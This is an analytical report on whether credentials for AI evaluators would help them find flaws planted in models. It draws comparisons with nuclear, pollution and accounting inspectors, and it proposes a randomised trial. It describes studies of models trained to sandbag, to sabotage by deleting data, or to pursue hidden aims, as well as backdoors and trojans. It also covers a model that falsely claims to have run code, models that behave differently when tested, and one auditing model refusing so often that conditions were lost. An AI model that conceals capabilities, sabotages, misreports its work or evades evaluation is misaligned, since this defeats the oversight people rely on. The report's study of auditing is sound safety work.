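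The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system. The researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

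Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59 percent did. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution in response. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Their training and credentials were the same, so the difference came from the incentives.

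The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from the repeat measurements. False reports were also routine before it began, which left a lot of room for improvement. Changing who pays inspectors would achieve much less where they are already fairly honest. The question of who pays also arises for AI evaluators paid by the developers they test.

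### A longer route to the same licence

The studies above give little evidence about the effect of credentials, because nearly everyone in them had whatever credential the job required. Accountants provide a better test. US states used to let people become certified public accountants with about four years of college. Most states raised the requirement at different times to 150 credit hours, or about five years, while candidates kept taking the same national examination.

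*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) used the staggered timing of the rule change to compare accountants who qualified under the old and new rules. The longer requirement reduced the number of people entering the profession, keeping out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it did no better on measures of quality such as career outcomes, and they left public accounting at similar rates.

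The comparison is strong because a state's timing had little to do with any individual accountant's ability. But career success is only an indirect sign of whether an accountant notices errors in a company's books. All the accountants were licensed, so the study compares a longer requirement with a shorter one and cannot show what would happen without a licence. The extra year also did not have to cover error detection.

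### What carries over to nuclear plants

None of these results gives a number that one could apply directly to the NRC. They are more useful for deciding which explanations are plausible:

| What differs between inspectors | Main evidence | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Training in specific skills | Factory audits, drug plants | Fairly well, especially for specialities such as dry casks |
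| Experience and recent practice | Factory audits, drug plants | Fairly well for specialists who inspect rarely |
| Fresh eyes | Restaurants, medical devices, factory audits | Well for visiting teams, less well for resident inspectors |
| Who pays | Gujarat, factory audits | Poorly for NRC inspectors, better for ultrasonic examiners |
| The credential itself | Accountants | Poorly |

Training probably increases findings in nuclear inspections too, but the size of the effect may differ. NRC inspectors already have up to two years of preparation, so one more course may add less than it did for a factory auditor. But a course on a subject new to the inspector, such as corrosion under insulation, could add more. Even if the 2 percent gain per course held at nuclear plants, ten courses would raise findings by only a little over 20 percent. The additional time in Region II's dry cask inspections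 could easily have had a larger effect.

The evidence that inspectors new to a site find more is harder to apply to resident inspectors, whose job is to know one plant well. Residents can spot changes that a visitor would not recognise, and they spend far more time at their plant than any FDA investigator in the medical device study did. But they may also stop noticing what has always been there. The NRC's regional teams partly make up for this, though the agency's plan to move some specialist work to residents will reduce that benefit. The outsiders who inspected Region II's casks in 2021 also had the advantage of being new, but at the rates in the restaurant study, that would explain only about one of the six violations they found.

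The results from Gujarat have little bearing on NRC inspectors, who are government employees and whom plants cannot choose or dismiss. They are more relevant to ultrasonic examiners, who work for the plants or their contractors. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary repair for the plant, while a missed crack may go undiscovered for years. A demanding practical test shows that these examiners can find cracks, but it cannot remove the pressure to avoid false alarms on the job.

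## How well AI evaluators find flaws planted in models

AI researchers have built tests that resemble the ones ultrasonic examiners take on known cracks. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask evaluators to find it without telling them what it is. Human evaluators have done very well in some of these tests and badly in another. On the largest benchmark, the best-equipped automated auditors find just under 60 percent of the flaws. Access, tools and time all seem to affect how often evaluators succeed, but nobody appears to have tested whether their training or credentials do.

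### Three teams out of four

In an influential early test, Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic, a hidden aim (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The aim was to exploit errors in "reward models", which score a model's answers during training (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The model had learned of 52 supposed biases of reward models from documents about an invented academic paper, and it acted on 47 of them. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor.

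Evaluators had to discover the aim behind the chocolate, not only find the chocolate itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded.

With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives three reasons why it is hard to repeat the test with more people: auditors cannot take the test again once they know the answer, they vary in skill, and there are too few experts for a large sample. The test also included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often evaluators raise false alarms.

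### Blind tests with harmless models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, which could lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which ones. The second team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, question the models and examine their internal activity, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, which can bring out hidden abilities.

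In the first phase, the evaluators classified only one of the five models correctly, and the only model they were confident about deploying was a sandbagger. In the second phase, they caught that sandbagger and cleared one of the harmless models. But they became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had correctly flagged in the first phase, so their score rose only to two out of five.

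Guessing by coin toss would get two and a half right on average, and one or none right about 19 percent of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the evaluators were worse than chance. Many of their errors were false alarms about odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026 in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues). The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

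| | UK institute, first phase | UK institute, second phase | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Evaluators' time | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours | 2 hours, after an automated audit |
| Did the models conceal the flaw? | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but concealment probably mattered most. One of Anthropic's saboteur models even wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company.

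Without Bowman, the agent would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent's summaries of individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. Its recognition rate was therefore high and its recording rate low. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent could have managed alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

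### Automated auditors and 56 flawed models

Researchers can run automated auditors repeatedly, because each run starts without the answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave agents the same task that Marks and colleagues had given their four teams. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time and often fixated on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

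That gain is smaller than it seems. If the attempts were independent, at least one of only four agents would succeed about 43 percent of the time. Either the agents tended to miss the same flaws, as ultrasonic examiners do with difficult cracks, or correct answers were lost when the results were pooled. Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

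The AuditBench benchmark is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in four ways, which made 56 flawed models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. It listed ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Adding the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised success to 58.0 percent. Some tools lowered the success rate. One that adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest cut success to 22.3 percent, partly because it led models to admit to faults they did not have.

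How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Agents stronger than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, may do better.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. Agents using it succeeded on AuditBench 59 percent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next best tool at 53 percent, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0 percent for theirs, so the lead is negligible.

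AuditBench does not measure false alarms well, because it has no harmless models and does not penalise wrong guesses. An agent that always included flattery in its list of ten guesses would get credit for finding it in every model where it had been planted.

Shenoy and colleagues do report a false-alarm rate for sandbagging. When they applied their tool to the two sandbagging models from the UK test, 33.0 percent of the responses described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for similar AuditBench models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such response raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10 percent to only about 19 percent. An evaluator could collect many responses from each model, but two sandbagging models are too few to show how well that would work.

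*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a method for finding flaws that appear only in unusual situations. The evaluator briefly trains a small part of the model on overt examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up faster than one that does not.

Kane and colleagues tried this on five flawed models and five matching sound ones. Ten standard ways of drawing out the flaws had failed to distinguish the flawed models from the sound ones, but the new method did so in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, though Kane and colleagues had chosen the ones that showed their behaviour most clearly. The evaluator has to suspect a particular behaviour before using the method, and nobody has yet compared it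 with others in a realistic audit.

### Access, tools, time and experience

Better access generally helped evaluators find the planted flaws. Being able to train the models let the UK evaluators catch a sandbagging model they had missed. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to finding its hidden aim.

By 2026, some agents could find a model's hidden aim without seeing any training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool made little difference to how many of the model's individual quirks the agents found.

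More access could also make agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than those that could search all of it. Agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, where they expected problems to start, so they covered less of the relevant data because the revealing documents were in the first stage.

The same applies to tools. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered one particular tool, the agent never used it. Another tool, Petri, holds test conversations with a model and summarises them. Agents that read its summaries tested the model themselves only about a third as often, so they found some behaviours more often and others less:

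| Planted behaviour | Chat only | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation (one version) | 1 of 16 runs | 15 of 16, with a tool that starts the model's replies in many different ways |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with Petri |

Agents find some flaws almost every time and others almost never, as was the case with cracks in the ultrasonic trials, so using a different tool may help much more than repeating the same search.

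*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared automated auditors that received example transcripts, a real codebase or neither, and found that this could affect what they elicited from a model. When GPT-5.6 audited models to see whether they would comply with harmful requests, it refused so often that the researchers lost two of the three conditions.

The UK evaluators were clearly short of time. They did not train one of the harmless models at all, and they did not train any model on two of the tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have let the evaluators catch the second sandbagger and made them less suspicious of that harmless model. That might have raised the evaluators' score to four out of five, but Taylor and colleagues already knew the answers when they found this.

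Real investigations can involve far more material. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help read them, and OpenAI had to raise its usage limit tenfold. METR described the AI agents it relied on as often unreliable.

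The evidence on experience is much weaker. Bowman was experienced and did well, but he was one person, the models did not conceal the flaws he was looking for, and no beginner tried the same task.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) has a larger sample of 71 human auditors, who tried to make AI systems fail, but the systems had no planted flaws. The average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0 percent without an AI assistant to 14.2 percent with one. Thirty-five of the auditors never succeeded in either condition, so the average for the other 36 rose from about 8 to 28 percent.

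Whether the results suggest that half of the auditors lacked the necessary skill depends on how often they tried. If all of them were equally skilled, about 56 percent would fail every time by chance with three attempts in each condition, but only about 14 percent would with ten.

None of these experiments appears to have varied evaluators' training or credentials, or to have published success rates broken down by either. Their write-ups usually give team size, hours and access. Researchers could make the comparison fairly easily with AuditBench, because its models are public, but they would need to add some harmless models to count false alarms.

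### When several institutes test the same model

If two competent institutes test the same model and disagree, at least one of them has probably missed something or used a different standard. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of mostly government bodies, has run several joint exercises. The main lesson of the first was that small differences in method can greatly affect the results. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the members tested the model on two software platforms, compared their approaches and worked together to debug the code.

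Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. It examined whether results change with the language of the test, and how AI evaluators compare with human ones.

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), describes a third exercise, which tested AI agents that carry out tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the highest safety pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, pass rates had reached about 99 percent. The exercises also used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but a model that looks safe in conversation may look much less safe when it can act.

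Some disagreements were about what counts as a failure. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* notes that human and automated evaluators can reach different verdicts because they see the task and its context differently. An agent that shares a customer's details with a colleague may be doing its job or leaking data, depending on what the evaluator thinks the colleague should know. NRC inspectors had much the same difficulty distinguishing minor from more-than-minor problems.

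These exercises provide little evidence of how often independent evaluators would agree, because the institutes ran them mainly to improve methods and discussed their results with one another as they worked. Having several institutes each test the same flawed and harmless models without discussing their results would measure agreement better.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

The main objection to all of these tests is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model further on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained this way and found visible traces of the training in their internal activity. An evaluator who finds these traces may learn what the researchers trained the model on without noticing any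 bad behaviour. A real flaw might build up gradually over the whole of training and leave no such traces.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models were built by a team trying to defeat the evaluators, so accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect. A test like theirs may therefore be too pessimistic when the developer is careless rather than malicious. Detection rates also differ widely within AuditBench, which is another reason not to treat any single rate as an estimate for real models.

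Planted flaws may not resemble real ones, and one response is to make the test models more varied and natural. Sheshadri and colleagues used four training methods because nobody knows which produces flaws most like real ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes training such models to meet several criteria at once, including natural-looking internal activity. This should help, but it is hard to confirm that planted flaws resemble real ones when evaluators may have found only the real flaws that are easy to find.

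There is also some evidence that planted and natural flaws overlap. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years researching how to detect "trojans", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass. Some of the programme's methods could help find those too. But methods that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and large language models remained an unsolved problem. A method's success on one kind of planted flaw is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

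The most direct reply is to test methods on flaws that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Other researchers had discovered this flaw in a large automated search, but found no sign that the model lashes out at users or recommends hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the model's adjustable parameters on examples of each of the three behaviours. The false claims about code reached 64 percent of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviours reached zero.

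This result is encouraging, but it covers one model and three behaviours, and the answer key came from another imperfect search. If that search had missed a real tendency to recommend drugs, a method that also missed it would have been marked correct.

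## What a credential for AI evaluators could be expected to change

Several organisations already certify people or firms that audit AI, and governments and researchers have proposed further schemes. None of these schemes appears to require candidates to find flaws planted in a model, although researchers now know how to build such tests. Credentials without such a test would probably do little to help evaluators find more flaws, but they could help evaluators get better access to models and report their findings more consistently.

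### The credentials that exist or are planned

The most established credentials concern how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. Certification bodies check whether companies meet it, and their auditors can do this well without testing a model. In July 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published requirements for those bodies as ISO/IEC 42006. Its final draft has sections on impartiality, liability, staff competence and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge. In April 2026 a US accreditation board cleared the accounting firm Aprio to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

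ISACA, an association of IT auditors, certifies individuals. Its Advanced in AI Audit exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. Candidates must already hold an auditing or accounting credential, and in July 2025 ISACA added six to the list it accepts. Holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, with no second exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*. The exam tests knowledge, so someone could pass it by knowing what a hidden trigger is without ever having found one.

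The UK has no official credential yet. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government considered certifying individuals, certifying assurance firms' processes, and accrediting the firms. It thought certifying or registering individuals had the most potential in the near term, but warned that it might be too early to set up a regulated profession. It also found the quality of existing certificates hard to judge, and noted that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

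In June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS's *AI assurance* shows that the choice between certification and registration is still open. In September the institute's deputy president was still calling for the AI industry to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

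The European Union has gone furthest in defining who should test the most advanced models. Its code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives three examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation team members: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed an established evaluation method; or three years of relevant work. All three rely on a person's track record rather than a test. Having built a widely used evaluation is decent evidence of ability, but a PhD is much weaker evidence that someone would notice a model hiding what it can do.

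*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, runs AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of leading AI companies but does not plan to become a regular auditor. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

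Under the proposal, auditors would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or alignment. An "auditor of auditors" would inspect their work and could revoke their accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. That would come closer to measuring missed flaws than a written exam does, though both auditors could miss the same ones.

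One existing scheme requires firms to complete a witnessed audit before they are fully accredited to audit AI agents against a standard called AIUC-1, according to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation. But AIUC, the company behind the standard, does the technical testing itself, as Zeltser points out in a critique of the scheme. The witnessed audit therefore probably shows how well a firm gathers and writes up evidence, not how well it finds flaws in an agent.

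| Credential or proposal | Who would hold it | Status in December 2026 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | In force | Process and auditors' knowledge |
| ISACA's AI audit certificate | Experienced auditors | Available | Knowledge |
| UK assurance profession | Individuals | In development | Undecided |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation teams and outside evaluators | In force, voluntary | Education and experience |
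| Accreditation for frontier AI auditors | Individuals and firms | Proposed | Knowledge and process; a test of detection is possible but not specified |
| AIUC-1 accreditation | Audit firms | Available | Process, during a real audit |

### Coverage, recognition and recording

A credential could affect each of the three rates that determine how many of a model's flaws are reported. It would have the least direct effect on coverage, because developers largely decide how much time and access evaluators get. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and can strongly influence its timing, scope and publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which presents the developers' view, describes outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate". A skilled evaluator can make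 better choices about what to examine, but cannot search training data that the developer withholds.

The EU code requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators adequate access, which may include a model's internal activity and versions with the fewest safety measures. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Three people working full-time for that long would have about 480 hours, twice what the UK AI Security Institute's team had in its sandbagging test. Words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave developers a lot of discretion, but these provisions could still raise coverage more than any exam.

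A credential might also raise coverage by making developers more willing to give evaluators access. Two of the code's three conditions for outside evaluators are that they have good information security and agree to protect commercial secrets, neither of which concerns finding flaws. If a credential certified that evaluators met both conditions, it could increase their access without making them more skilled.

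Training could help most with recognition, particularly if it teaches specific skills, as the useful courses for factory auditors did. For AI evaluators, that would mean practice in drawing out a model's hidden abilities, choosing between tools, and telling dangerous behavior from behavior that is only odd. A general course on AI governance would teach little of this.

An exam could also raise the average recognition rate by keeping out weak evaluators. That effect seems small for ultrasonic examiners, probably because most candidates are similarly skilled. AI evaluators may vary more in skill, in which case a practical test would screen out more weak candidates.

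Automated agents now do much of the search for flaws, so certifying only people would leave that part untested. A credential for AI evaluation would also need to cover tools and procedures, as the rules for ultrasonic testing do. Otherwise, an excellent evaluator could qualify and then rely on an agent that misses most flaws.

What evaluators record depends on what they consider worth reporting and what they are free to report. Shared definitions could make reports more consistent, but inconsistency among the NRC's regions shows that a common qualification does not guarantee this. Freedom to report depends mostly on contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that bars payment from depending on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Such rules would help uncredentialed evaluators as much as credentialed ones.

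Suppose evaluators can examine 30 percent of a model's flaws, recognise half of those and report 80 percent of the ones they recognise. They would then report 12 percent of all the flaws. Training that raised the recognition rate to 60 percent would increase this to 14.4 percent, while doubling coverage would increase it to 24 percent. To reach 24 percent through training alone, evaluators would have to recognise every flaw they examined.

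### What supporters and critics can say to each other

Supporters of credentials argue that customers need protection from incompetent evaluators. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and said the quality of their services was unclear. An evaluator who misses every problem can look the same as one who has examined a safe model, so competition will not necessarily drive out bad evaluators. An exam could at least exclude people who lack basic knowledge.

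Critics can reply that nobody has settled what the basics are. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft*, which set out plans for a general standard on AI testing, left out specific methods because they were changing so quickly. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US standards bodies did not invite people to join new work on managing frontier AI risks until June 2026. The UK government also worried that certifying assurance processes could suggest a consensus that does not exist.

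Since then, the international network of AI institutes has published guidance for outside evaluators, in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute says this is the first best-practice document the network has completed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance covers only automated evaluations of language models. The network's members were still discussing how best to evaluate agents.

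The lack of settled methods is a good objection to a written exam but a weaker one to a practical test. In a practical test, a candidate could use any method that finds the planted flaws without too many false alarms. Examiners would not have to agree on the best technique, and candidates could adopt a new one as soon as it worked. However, examiners could plant only the kinds of flaws they had thought of.

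Credentials may also go out of date quickly. Someone who passed ISACA's exam in the summer of 2025 need not renew the certificate until 2028, but two promising tools for exposing hidden aims and behaviours appeared in 2026. Brundage and colleagues accept that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months. They propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. Another option is a yearly practical test on new models, but this would take up the time of people who are already scarce.

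The scarcity of qualified, independent evaluators is probably the most practical objection to a credential. UK assurance firms report that they struggle to hire people with the right skills, and many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. If a credential raised findings per audit by 20 percent but cut the number of audits by 17 percent, total findings would stay about the same. In the accountancy study, requiring an extra year of education reduced the number of entrants without improving their quality.

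A strict credential could leave some models with no outside evaluation by making qualified evaluators harder to find. The EU code lets a developer go without outside evaluation if it searches early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when assessing the model's risks.

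Supporters have two good replies. First, Brundage and colleagues would let people without the credential do limited work within an audit, much as the NRC lets technical experts support its qualified inspectors, and would train academics to work as auditors part-time. Second, a public list of accredited evaluators would make it harder for a developer to claim that it could find nobody, but only if the list were long enough and the people on it were available.

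Credentials can also make evaluators more accountable, because an evaluator can lose a credential. Financial auditors of US public companies answer to an oversight board that Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They acknowledge that auditing could turn into box-ticking, with companies and auditors working towards whatever the standards measure.

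A credential that people misunderstand could do harm. A customer may think that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means a company's models are safe, when it shows only that an auditor approved of how the company manages AI. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by having auditors state the scope of the audit and one of four levels of assurance in every report. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a well-trained auditor has to take some of what the company says on trust, and any credential issued now should make that clear.

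Finally, a credential might give evaluators the standing to demand access, because lawmakers could grant legal rights to accredited evaluators more easily than to anyone who asks. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect auditors who follow established best practices from lawsuits and account suspensions. But a credential does not oblige a developer to cooperate. NRC inspectors can enter plants because federal rules require the companies to admit them, and their qualification determines only who may inspect alone. It seems better to establish a right of access first and then decide who may use it, since better access has already helped evaluators find planted flaws and nobody has shown that a credential does.

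### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear plants change slowly, so an inspector who learned about boric acid corrosion in 1980 could have used that knowledge throughout a career. AI developers may replace a model within months. Even without a replacement, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, because companies keep adjusting models and the software around them. Experience probably loses its value faster for AI evaluators than for nuclear inspectors, so the nuclear evidence may overstate how long a qualification stays useful.

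Nuclear regulators also have decades of records on how equipment fails. Trainers can use these records to teach inspectors what a corroding bolt looks like and how often a small leak becomes serious. AI evaluators have a much shorter record, and the flaws they know about may be mainly the ones that are easy to find. A course based on those flaws could leave evaluators unprepared for others.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas a crack stays the same during an inspection. If the model's behavior conceals a flaw, the evaluator never sees evidence of it, so better recognition does not help. The EU code therefore requires developers to use the best available techniques to reduce the risk of deception during tests, and lists further training of the model as one option. Teaching evaluators these techniques could raise coverage as well as recognition.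 Nuclear plant staff can also tidy up before an inspection, but they cannot temporarily undo a pipe's corrosion.

Independence is also harder in AI, because evaluators often depend on developers for fees or future access. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. To stay under 15 percent, a firm needs at least seven clients. The lead drafters of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, so a firm that audits nothing else would need a large share of them as clients. Skills that help government inspectors report more problems may therefore help AI evaluators less.

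AI is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can copy a flawed model and give every evaluator the same access to it.

### A trial with planted flaws

The quickest trial would be to recruit evaluators with and without a credential and randomly assign them models with planted flaws. Random assignment would stop one group from getting all the easy models, but differences in experience between the groups would still confound the comparison.

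A better version would recruit people with similar backgrounds who all want the credential. A lottery would decide who takes the course and exam before the trial and who takes them afterwards. Everyone who took the course would stay in the trial, including those who failed the exam. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of the training, and comparing people who passed with people who failed would show how well the exam predicts detection.

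The number of attempts needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' detection rates, the standard formula is:

attempts per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference when there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For detection rates of 50 and 70 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 attempts per group. Smaller effects need far more:

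| Detection without the credential | Detection with it | Independent attempts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | about 36 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

A trial with only 20 attempts per group would detect the difference between rates of 50 and 70 percent about a quarter of the time, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the credential didn't work.

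The attempts must also be independent, but attempts by the same person are not, because a good evaluator tends to succeed at most of them. The usual correction multiplies the number of attempts needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of attempts per person and r measures how similar one person's results are. If each evaluator examines six flawed models and r is 0.2, the number doubles to 180 attempts per group, which requires 30 evaluators in each group, or 60 in total.

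Each evaluator should also examine a few harmless models, perhaps three, without knowing how many there are. Otherwise, a course that only made people more suspicious would appear to work, as may have happened with the ultrasonic examiners of the 1980s. With nine models per person and one day per model, the trial would take 540 working days. At an assumed $1,000 a day, it would cost $540,000 before computing, which seems cheap compared with training and certifying a whole profession without evidence that it helps.

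Recruiting participants might be harder than funding the trial. The UK's AI assurance sector employs an estimated 12,500 people, but probably few of them test frontier models. The academics whom Brundage and colleagues hope to train would be good candidates. NIST might be a suitable host because it already runs a programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment. The programme launched in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), and NIST would need to adapt it to test evaluators instead of models.

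The researchers could measure coverage, recognition and recording separately by logging every test the evaluators run. A flaw would count as covered if the evaluator obtained an output or internal signal that revealed it, as recognised if the evaluator's private notes identified it, and as recorded if it appeared in the final report. The scorers should not know which group each evaluator belonged to.

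The trial could also compare the effect of training with the effect of access. Half of each group would get permission to fine-tune the models and twice as much time, while the other half would get only basic access. The trial could then estimate both effects with the same 60 people. Testing whether training helps more when access is good would take about four times as many people, if the extra benefit were as large as the main effect of training.

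The people who plant the flaws should have no contact with those who design the course, or the course may teach what the trial tests. They should also plant many kinds of flaw, because even a large trial with only three kinds would show little about any others. It would help to include some flaws that nobody planted, such as the open model's false claims to have run code. If training improves detection of planted flaws but not of these, the evaluators have probably learned to spot how researchers alter models.
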